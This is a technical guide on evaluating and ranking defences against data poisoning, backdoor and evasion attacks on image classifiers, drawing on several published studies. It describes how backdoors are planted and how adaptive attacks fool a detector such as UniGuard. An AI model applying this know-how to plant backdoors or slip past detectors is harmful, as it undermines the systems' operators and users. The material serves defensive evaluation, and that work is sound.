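The benefit of a defence is the utility it adds under attack, and its cost is the utility it loses without one. Installing it is worthwhile only if

**benefit > ((1 − q) / q) × cost**

One line of the published derivation adds the cost instead of subtracting it, but this final condition is correct.

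With accuracy as the utility, E raises accuracy by 58 points under attack and lowers it by 8 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if q is above 8/66, or 12%. B raises the share of marked photographs classified correctly (R-Acc) by 83 points and loses 3 points otherwise, so its threshold is 3.5%. P gains 18 points and loses 1, which gives a threshold of 5.3%. For B and E, q is the share of inputs that carry an attack, while for P it is the chance that somebody has poisoned the training data. B's lower threshold therefore doesn't make it a better choice than P.

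These thresholds look high because they are based on the assumption that an error under attack is no worse than an ordinary one. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, E's threshold falls from 12% to 0.14%. The result then depends mostly on an estimate of harm, which no robustness test can provide.

### Where the attack frequencies would come from

ID.me's count of attempts to fool its identity checks comes without a total to compare it against, and it covers people trying to pass as somebody else. It therefore helps little in estimating how often someone would attack a road-sign system.

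An operator's own records are also weak evidence of how likely an attack is. If the yearly probability of a backdoor attempt is constant, ten years without an attempt rule out only probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability of 0.5%, where E and B change places, would take about 600 years of records without an attempt, pooled across many similar systems. Both figures assume that operators would notice an attempt.

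The Software Engineering Institute report notes that q may be unknown and suggests repeating the analysis over a range of values. The team could report, for instance, that B ranks first if the yearly chance of a backdoor attempt is above 0.5%, before accounting for lost accuracy. Readers who disagree about the probability could still use that result.

If evasion attempts happen several times a year, the team should use the expected number of attempts instead of a probability. Installing a defence may also change what attackers do. If B leads would-be backdoor attackers to try evasion instead, the $184,000 figure overstates its saving.

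### The attacker's cost

The team could instead measure how much work each defence creates for an attacker. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Umeå University), Meyers (2025) measures this work in time. One reason is that measuring accuracy is a slow way to check for rare failures. Meyers argues that even the weakest safety-critical standards would require millions of test samples, too many to run after every software change.

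The thesis borrows two quantities from the study of mechanical failures:

**adversarial failure rate = incorrect predictions on attacked inputs / attack time**

**time to failure = total attack time / number of failures**

If an attack runs for 100 seconds and makes the model misclassify 500 photographs, the failure rate is five per second and the time to failure is 0.2 seconds.

Meyers then compares the cost of building a model with the cost of a successful attack, using a measure called the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH), so that developers can reject a vulnerable design early. A simple version divides training time by time to failure. If the model in the example took ten hours to train, the ratio is 36,000 seconds divided by 0.2 seconds, or 180,000, which means the attacker could cause that many failures in the time the defender needed to train the model once.

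Experiments in the thesis suggest that this imbalance can grow with the size of the system. Meyers and two colleagues attacked support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers than neural networks. Training time grew with the square of the number of training examples, while attack time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs attacked. Some attacks succeeded when the attacker had only one input.

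The researchers also added the attacked examples to the training data and retrained. The average error on ordinary inputs rose from 0.02% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. However, they labelled all the attacked examples as malicious, whereas adversarial training normally keeps the correct labels. This may explain part of the increase, so the result is weak evidence against E.

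Time to failure depends on the hardware as well as the defence. If each query takes twice as long because the model runs on a slower computer, the time to failure can double even though the attacker fools the model on the same photographs. A fair comparison would use the same hardware and also count the attacker's queries. Time also leaves out other burdens on the attacker, who may have to pay for equipment or risk arrest.

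#### Costs for poisoning and backdoors

The thesis concentrates on evasion. A tester could apply the same formula to poisoning and backdoor attacks, but would have to include the time an attacker needs to gain access, plant the data and wait for the defender to train a model. Computing time may be only a small part of the total.

The number of failures the attacker wants also matters. Suppose planting a backdoor takes 200 hours and each sticker then takes a minute, while finding an evasion attack takes an hour for each sign. Fooling ten signs takes about 20 hours per sign with a backdoor, compared with one hour with evasion. Fooling 1,000 signs takes 13 minutes per sign with a backdoor. Beyond about 200 signs, the backdoor takes less time than evasion, so a defence that stops backdoors could look more or less valuable depending on the size of the attack.

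For availability poisoning, it isn't clear which failures to count. The poisoned model makes more mistakes on everybody's photographs, and the total grows for as long as the system is in use. The time to failure would therefore fall every day without further work by the attacker.

Attack cost also does not measure harm. A defence that makes a minor attack very expensive may save the operator less than one that makes a catastrophic attack slightly harder. Attack cost is most useful when the team can estimate what an attacker stands to gain, because an attack that costs more than that is unlikely to be worth trying.

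### Certified guarantees

Defences could also be compared by the size of attack each one provably withstands, called its certificate. With randomised smoothing, the certificate is a distance, such as a total change of 0.5 to a photograph.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) instead gives poisoning certificates measured in training examples. In the earlier example, where 100 models voted 60 to 30, the certificate covered up to 14 inserted photographs.

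A budget of 14 photographs is neither larger nor smaller than a distance of 0.5, because the two are in different units. Testers can report certified accuracy for both, which is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated size. This puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1, but the budgets are still in different units.

A certificate's proof covers every attack within the budget, so a defence can't score well just because it was tested against a weak attack, as can happen in ordinary tests. But comparing certificates can still be unfair, because a low score may come from a loose proof rather than a weak defence.

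Voting defences can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers a photograph with a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data. The guarantee does not cover triggers that can fool the model on their own, as in evasion attacks.

#### One count for training and test changes

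Some certificates cover changes to both training and test data. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces feature partition aggregation, which is meant to resist poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks together. A feature is one measurement in the data, such as a pixel or a sensor reading. The defender divides the features, rather than the training examples, among several models and combines their predictions by vote.

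Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 30 again. Changing one feature affects only the model that uses it, even if the attacker changes that feature in every training and test example. The prediction therefore stays the same if the attacker changes any 14 features, whether in the training data, the test data or both. Of these methods, this one comes closest to a single budget for all three threats.

It suits a system that gets its measurements from several suppliers, one of which might be compromised. It is less suitable for the road signs, where a yellow square of 10 × 10 pixels changes 100 features and a standard evasion attack changes nearly every feature in the image by a small amount. Both attacks change more than the 14 features the certificate covers. The single budget works only because the paper limits how many features attackers can change, but not how much they can change each one.

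#### Separate limits for each stage

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe an attacker with four separate limits. These are the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defender makes a prediction as follows:

1. Draw a small random sample, called a bag, from the training data.
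2. Add random noise to the examples in the bag and, if necessary, change some labels at random.
3. Add noise to the test input.
4. Train a model on the bag and record its answer.
5. Repeat with many bags and choose the most common answer.

An altered example is often left out of the bag, and when it is included, the noise hides part of its effect. To prove that the answer is safe, Rose and Oprea calculate how much the attacker could change the probabilities of the different noisy datasets. They measure that change with f-divergences, which quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

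The simplest version uses the total variation distance. If the attacker leaves the labels alone and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), the distance is at most

**τ = Σₛ P(s) × δ(√(s × ε_train² + ε_test²) / σ)**

Here s is the number of altered examples in the bag, and P(s) is the probability of that number. The total change is at most ε_train for each training example and ε_test for the test input, and σ is the amount of noise. The function δ(r) is 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

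The attack can take at most a share τ of the votes from the winning answer and add at most τ to its nearest rival, so the prediction is safe if its lead is greater than 2τ. The table uses the formula to calculate the lead a prediction needs, as a share of all votes, for invented settings with bags of 50 examples and both σ and ε_train equal to 1.

| Altered training examples | No change to the test input | Change of up to 0.5 | Change of up to 1 |
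|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.76 | More than 1 |

If the winning answer has 80% of the votes and its nearest rival has 10%, the lead is 0.70. The certificate then covers 2% altered training data with no trigger, or 1% with a trigger of size 0.5, but not 2% with that trigger. This joint certificate therefore has separate budgets for altered data and trigger size, and increasing one reduces how large the other can be. Rose and Oprea report the whole set of permitted combinations instead of reducing it to one number. Two defences could each cover combinations that the other does not, and the proof would not establish which is better.

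#### Results of the joint certificates

Earlier methods covered fewer combinations. BagFlip, from 2022, also uses random bags and can cover changes to the test input, but it counts altered features and cannot use a limit on the size of each change. RAB, a 2023 method for backdoors, trains on the full training set, and its guarantee assumes a limit on the total size of all changes to that set. If an attacker alters 100 examples by 1 each, the total change in L2 norm is √100, or 10, and RAB needs enough noise to mask a change of that size. A bag of 50 examples from a dataset with 1% poison contains only half an altered example on average.

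Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on MNIST-17, a set of handwritten ones and sevens. In the backdoor test, the trigger could be as large as the change to each training example. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, while their method still certified over 45% of predictions with 2% poisoned.

This is a clear improvement on RAB but not yet good protection. A program that always answered "one" would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answer, so its certified accuracy would be about 50% at any budget, which is higher than the 45%.

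The defence also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the MNIST experiments and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The benefit of limiting the size of each change disappeared quickly as the limit rose, and on MNIST the certificates with a limit of 2 were almost the same as those with no limit.

### One event for two threats

A detector that checks inputs while the model is in use can catch both evasion and backdoor attacks, because both need an altered input to reach the model. In each case, the tester can count how many altered inputs the detector flags. *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, UniGuard.

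UniGuard records how each layer of the model responds to an input and compresses these responses to the same length. It then treats the layers as steps in a time series. Another network summarises the series, and a detector checks whether the summary resembles those of ordinary inputs. This detector is trained only on clean examples, so the defender does not need to know which attack to expect.

Fu and colleagues used one threshold for both backdoor and evasion attacks, set to reject 1% of clean inputs. They tested ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with five backdoor triggers and seven evasion attacks. UniGuard flagged 98.7% to 99.4% of the inputs with triggers and at least 96% of the evasion examples. It rejected 0.6% to 1.0% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests.

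Detectors built for one threat did much worse on the other. TED, a backdoor detector, flagged 51.5% of the examples from a simple evasion attack. NIC, which mainly targets evasion, flagged 38% of the inputs with a basic patch trigger. The researchers could compare these detectors directly because they measured the same event at the same false-alarm setting.

#### How adaptive attacks change the comparison

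Fu and colleagues also tested UniGuard against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to make altered inputs produce ordinary-looking internal responses. Set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged 89.4% of the inputs with triggers and 87.3% of the evasion examples. Its actual false-alarm rates were 8.3% and 7.6%. At the higher rate, a system that reads a million ordinary signs a year would reject 83,000 of them.

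The detection rates suggest that UniGuard is slightly better against backdoors, but they don't account for how often the attack works. Fu and colleagues counted only evasion examples that had already fooled the model. Having to avoid the detector reduced the share of attempts that fooled the model from 85% to 16%. If UniGuard misses 12.7% of these successful examples, only about 2% of all evasion attempts both fool the model and get past the detector.

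The adaptive backdoor remained almost as effective as before. If nearly every input with a trigger fools the model, the 10.6% that UniGuard misses are nearly all successful attacks. The backdoor therefore succeeds about five times as often as evasion over all attempts, which reverses the ranking by detection rate. A better shared measure for comparing threats is how often an altered input gets past the detector and fools the model.

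Fu and colleagues leave out availability poisoning, which gives a detector no altered input to flag when the model is in use. A shared detection rate can therefore compare defences against backdoors and evasion, but it cannot score the data filter.

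## Testing every defence against every threat and reporting the results

A shared unit does not help compare defences on threats they have not been tested against. The team has only three of the nine possible results for the data filter (P), the backdoor remover (B) and the adversarially trained model (E), because each has been tested only against the threat it was designed to counter.

| Defence | Poisoning: accuracy | Backdoor: attack success | Evasion: robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
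|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 98% | 0% | 94% |
| P | 88% | Untested | Untested | 93% |
| B | Untested | 8% | Untested | 91% |
| E | Untested | Untested | 58% | 86% |

The team can conclude from this table that each defence did better than no defence against its own threat, in the test its developers ran. It can also compare the defences on clean accuracy, the only column with a result in every row, where P loses least. It cannot tell which defence gives the best overall protection or which has the least serious weak point.

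Suppose the share of damage removed in each untested cell could be anything from 0 to 1. P's average over the three threats then lies between 0.25 and 0.92, B's between 0.31 and 0.97, and E's between 0.21 and 0.87, so any of the three defences could come first or last. Filling the empty cells with zeros would put B first, but it would count tests that nobody ran as failures. The share can also be negative, because a defence against one threat can make the model more vulnerable to another.

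A few cells need no experiment. For example, if the backdoor comes in a downloaded model, P's backdoor cell should read "does not apply". To test the rest, with four rows, three versions of the training data (clean, poisoned and with triggers) and five repeats, the team would need at most 60 trained models, because it can run the evasion tests on the models trained on clean data.

Few tools support this. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) surveys 11 software libraries for testing models and finds none suited to measuring how a defence affects risks it was not designed for. The library it introduces covers eight risks, including privacy and fairness, and measures each separately. Its only poisoning attacks are backdoors, so the team would have to supply its own test for the poisoning column.

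### Adversarial training and backdoors

The cell for E against backdoors has received the most study. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class and all with correct labels. (On ImageNet, where one class is about 0.1% of the images, the 5% is presumably a share of that class.)

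| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made evasion harder but also made the backdoor more effective. A defence with a mathematical guarantee against evasion had the same side effect, raising the backdoor's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

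Weng and colleagues' explanation for this is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint patterns that a small perturbation could erase and to rely on bold ones. A sticker that always appears with one class is a bold pattern, so the model learns it readily. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also strengthened a fainter trigger that only removed the blue from a few pixels.

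They varied the trigger's type, size, position and frequency. In all 23 comparisons they report, including the original three, the backdoor worked better on the adversarially trained model. But all these triggers appeared on correctly labelled images, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. In its summary assessment of the paper (the meta-review, 2020), NeurIPS proposed the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so more often pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

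Later experiments support the narrower reading. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the earlier finding incomplete because it ignored the size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, they too found that attack success rose with perturbation size, reaching 100% at 12/255. At 16/255, attack success dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

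The kind of perturbation mattered even more. When Gao and colleagues trained the model on images whose pixels had been shifted slightly, instead of recoloured, the patch succeeded only 3% of the time and clean accuracy was 84%. Random shifts that reduced accuracy by the same amount left attack success at 45%, so the benefit came from searching for harmful shifts. But training on harmful shifts worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, whereas the usual training on colour changes, at 4/255, cut that attack's success from 98.5% to 4.6%.

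Results for adversarial training against backdoors also differ between papers. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), it cut backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%, depending on the share of poisoned data. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), it raised robust accuracy on three networks but did not reduce the success of Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation.

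*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises five studies by saying that models made robust to certain evasion attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Depending on the trigger and the training, the effect can be large in either direction or absent. The team therefore can't fill E's backdoor cell from the literature and has to test E against the triggers it expects.

#### Effects on other defences

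Weng and colleagues also found that adversarial training changes how well backdoor defences work. When the model had ordinary training, every image that activation clustering, which filters the training data, removed from CIFAR-10 was poisoned. With adversarial training, only 48% of the removed images were poisoned. Neural Cleanse, which repairs a finished model, worked better with adversarial training. After the repair, a complex trigger succeeded 1.2% of the time on the adversarially trained model and 39.3% of the time on the ordinary one.

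The differences could come partly from the attack, because the poison was mislabelled for the ordinary models and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones. Still, a team that installs E should repeat its tests of P and B on the new model.

Even a table with all nine cells filled would leave out attackers who combine methods. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) reports that tampering with a model and altering its inputs amplify each other, so an attacker who does some of both can achieve more than the separate tests would indicate.

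### Accuracy lost by particular groups

A defence's side effects can also affect some inputs and not others. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022) tested several poisoning defences and found that many gained robustness by treating parts of the population less fairly. Baracaldo and colleagues propose a measure of this discrimination in the paper and recommend adding it to standard evaluations.

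One likely cause is that many filters remove unusual examples, and examples from a small group are unusual. The survey by Duddu and colleagues describes this problem for poisoning defences and reports that adversarial training can also widen the gaps between groups.

Average clean accuracy can hide a large loss on a small group of inputs. P lowers clean accuracy by one point overall. Suppose 5% of the photographs were taken at night and the filter discards many of those as outliers. If the whole loss falls on night photographs, accuracy on them drops by 20 points. A table of defences therefore needs to include clean accuracy for the groups that matter, such as night photographs and rare signs, as well as overall.

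*SoK*, a 2023 review by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (not the review of backdoor defences with the same short title), offers a general theory of side effects. They conjecture that defences affect unrelated risks by changing how far a model overfits or memorises its training data. They measure memorisation of one example as

**memorisation = P(correct label when the example is in the training data) − P(correct label when it is not)**

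If a model labels a photograph of a rare sign correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, the model's memorisation of that photograph is 0.60. Adversarial training makes it easier to discover whether a particular photograph was in the training data, a privacy risk that none of the three threats covers. The theory can help researchers guess which empty cells to test first, but the adversarial-training results above show why a guess isn't enough to fill a cell.

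### Installing two defences together

Before adding a second defence, the team has to know whether it will interfere with the first. Duddu and colleagues say that two defences align if neither affects the risk the other targets, if the earlier one reduces the risk the later one targets, or if one already provides the other's protection. They conflict if the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or overrides the earlier one's changes.

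Watermarking a model can conflict with removing backdoors from it. An owner can plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark and later use it to prove that somebody copied the model. If the owner fine-tunes the model to remove malicious backdoors, this also removes the watermark. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, watermark accuracy was 99.9% without fine-tuning and 10.2% with it.

A simple rule from earlier research holds that two defences work together if they act at different stages: on the data, during training, or on the finished model. The watermark breaks that rule. Duddu and colleagues propose a longer one, which they call Def\Con:

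1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage. If they do, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Check whether the later defence changes the whole model or the whole dataset. If it does, expect a conflict, because it will override the earlier defence. If it changes only a few examples or outputs, or nothing, expect none.
3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor. If it does not, expect no conflict.
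4. If it does, check whether the later defence reduces that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect. If so, expect a conflict.

For three or more defences, the user checks them in pairs.

#### How accurate the rule is

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule recognises correctly. On eight pairs from earlier studies, Def\Con recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicting pairs, which gives (0.80 + 1)/2 = 90%. The simple rule scored 40%.

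They then tested 30 new pairs themselves. Def\Con scored 86% and the simple rule 36%. The 86% includes one pair that conflicted at first and became compatible after the researchers adjusted its settings. Without that adjustment Def\Con scores 81%. (The paper credits the simple rule with 18 correct predictions out of 30, but its own counts give 16, which is also the number that produces 36%.)

Answering "compatible" every time would score 50%, so the simple rule is worse than a constant answer, and beating that rule proves little. Def\Con does much better than 50%, but the evidence is narrow. Only seven of the 30 pairs conflicted after the adjustment, and the five that Def\Con identified were all watermarks followed by a backdoor defence, the mechanism that steps 3 and 4 describe.

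One of the two conflicts it missed involved the only one of the 30 pairs that combines an evasion defence with a backdoor defence. Duddu and colleagues adversarially trained a model and then pruned it to remove a backdoor. Robust accuracy on the clothing pictures fell from 76.6% with adversarial training alone to 46.0% with both defences, and on a set of faces it fell from 37.4% to zero. Clean accuracy returned to about the level of an undefended model, so pruning may have undone much of the adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the same parts of the network store both kinds of information, and no setting they tried solved the problem.

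The team is considering this kind of pair, so it should use the rule to decide which combinations to test first, not to replace the test.

#### Judging each defence by its own measure

The way Duddu and colleagues scored the pairs may be more useful to the team than the rule. They never combined robust accuracy, attack success and the other measures into one number. They compared each defence's own measure with two baselines, the result with no defence and the result with that defence alone, and sorted it into one of three classes:

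- similar to the defence alone, or better
- worse than the defence alone, but better than no defence
- no better than no defence

A pair counted as compatible only if every measure was in the top class on both datasets. Clean accuracy was judged separately, and a compatible pair counted as viable if it reduced accuracy by little more than the worse of its two defences did alone. This method needs no exchange rate between threats, because it compares each measure only with itself.

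Its weak point is the word "similar". Each result is an average of five runs, and some results varied widely between runs. On the face data, pruning alone left attack success at 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Pruning plus a watermark left it at 40.2%, with a standard deviation of 29, yet the pair still counted as compatible. That was probably the right decision, since this watermark alters only 0.2% of the model's answers and could hardly have restored the backdoor. But if chance can produce a 32-point gap between such averages, five runs are too few to rank these defences.

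### Ways to report without a single score

The simplest report is a profile, which has one row for each defence. It gives every result in its own unit, alongside the values with no defence, as in the table for P, B and E. A profile keeps the gaps visible and doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but the reader still has to make the decision, which gets harder as the number of rows grows.

A dominance check can shorten the list of defences. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the dominated defence, however they weight them.

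Gao and colleagues tested five defences against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. One defence was their own composite adversarial training, which trains on both colour changes and shifted pixels. Another, DPSGD, limits the influence of each training example and adds noise.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
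| Fine-pruning | 92.2% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 88.2% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.5% | 61.2% | 98.8% |
| DPSGD | 70.7% | 75.5% | 99.9% |

Composite training dominates both anti-backdoor learning and DPSGD on the two averages, but only DPSGD when each attack is considered separately. Against one clean-label attack, anti-backdoor learning was slightly better on both measures, with 83.4% accuracy and no successful attacks, compared with composite training's 82.2% accuracy and 0.2% attack success rate. A dominance check should therefore use the separate results, because averages can hide such exceptions.

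The dominance check also leaves "None" on the list, because every defence lowers clean accuracy. The check only removes options that are worse in every way, so the team still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection.

#### Minimum requirements

The team can settle that by setting a limit on one measure and choosing the best defence on another. For example, it could choose the defence with the lowest attack success among those that lose no more than two points of clean accuracy. No defence in the table above qualifies, because even fine-pruning loses 2.2 points. With a limit of three points, the team would choose fine-pruning, which still leaves attack success at 79%. With a limit of seven, it would choose NAD, and with a limit of 13, composite training.

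A second requirement can change the choice again. If no single attack may succeed more than 10% of the time, only composite training passes, because three of the seven attacks succeeded more often than that against NAD.

The two-point limit is realistic for some defences. In *Pick Your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum report repairing models after six poisoning attacks that planted backdoors, with at most a 2% loss of accuracy. The defender needed trusted copies of 1% of the data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. They argue for showing the whole curve of attack success against lost accuracy so that each defender can pick a point on it, and they do not recommend 2% as a general limit.

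The team can set requirements across threats without a common scale by giving each column its own threshold, such as at least 85% accuracy under poisoning, at most 10% backdoor success and at least 50% robust accuracy. P, B and E each meet one of these thresholds but have no results for the other two, so it is unknown whether any of them meets all three.

The team should set its limits before it sees the scores, because someone who knows the results can favour NAD or composite training by moving the accuracy limit from 12 points to 13. A strict cut-off also puts 9.9% and 10.1% in different categories, so the report should include the measured values and mention any defence that narrowly missed a limit.

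### Auditing a ranking before publication

Sometimes a purchasing rule or an editor requires a ranking anyway. The publisher can then at least check how much the order depends on choices that others might reasonably have made differently.

The publisher should test how the ranking changes with the formula, the set of defences or reference results used for conversion, the weights, and the attack budget. Three reasonable versions of each give 3⁴ = 81 rankings. The publisher should report how many of these put each defence first, how many keep each pair of defences in the same order, and which choice causes the changes. Readers need this information more than they need a third decimal place in the scores. For the packages X, Y and Z, raising the weight on evasion from 0.33 to 0.35 is enough for Z to replace X in first place.

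If X leads in 60 of the 81 rankings, that doesn't mean it has a 74% chance of being best, because adding formulas that favour X would raise the count. The versions also have to include choices the publisher would not have made. For example, Weng and colleagues varied their trigger in several ways without finding an exception, but Gao and colleagues found one by changing something else.

#### Repeated runs and rank intervals

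To check separately for the effects of chance, the publisher should repeat the whole procedure, including the poisoning, the training and the defence. The invented results below are the average shares of damage that the three packages removed in five complete runs.

| Run | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
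| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

To calculate a rank interval, the publisher uses a bootstrap, drawing five runs at random from these five, allowing repeats, then averaging each package's scores and ranking the packages. One draw might be runs 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives X and Z nearly equal averages (0.640 and 0.632). X ranks above Z in 74% of the 3,125 possible draws and above Y in 99%. Z ranks above Y in every draw.

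The 95% rank intervals are therefore 1 to 2 for both X and Z, and 3 for Y. These intervals support reporting that Y comes last, but five runs can't separate X from Z. Intervals from so few runs tend to be too narrow, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The *TARE* audit of backdoor defences resampled complete runs and calculated rank intervals. When many pairs of defences are compared, some gaps will look real by chance, so the audit used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. It also tested seven defences for a loss of accuracy on never-poisoned models. All seven had a significant loss by this method, but only five did under a stricter correction.

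For their main experiment, the auditors recorded their predictions in a dated file before running the new tests, and they report the predictions that failed. A publisher could record its formulas, weights and limits in the same way, so that readers can see which ones were set before the results were known.

### A checklist for readers of rankings

1. **What question does the ranking answer?** The best defence against one threat, the largest share of damage removed and the best purchase can be three different products.
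2. **Which cells did somebody test?** Look for a result for every defence against every threat in the total, and find out what the publisher put in the gaps.
3. **What would no defence score?** Compare each score with that value, not with zero.
4. **What does each defence cost when nobody attacks?** Look for clean accuracy, overall and for the groups of inputs that matter to you.
5. **Does the leader win on every measure?** If it doesn't, somebody's weights or limits put it first. Find out whose, and whether they chose them before seeing the results.
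6. **How many times did the testers repeat the whole procedure?** Treat defences with overlapping rank intervals as tied until further runs separate them.
7. **What would change the order?** Look for the weight, formula or attack budget at which the leader loses its place, and ask whether your own situation lies on the other side of it.
8. **Will you install more than one of the defences?** If so, ask for a test of the combination.
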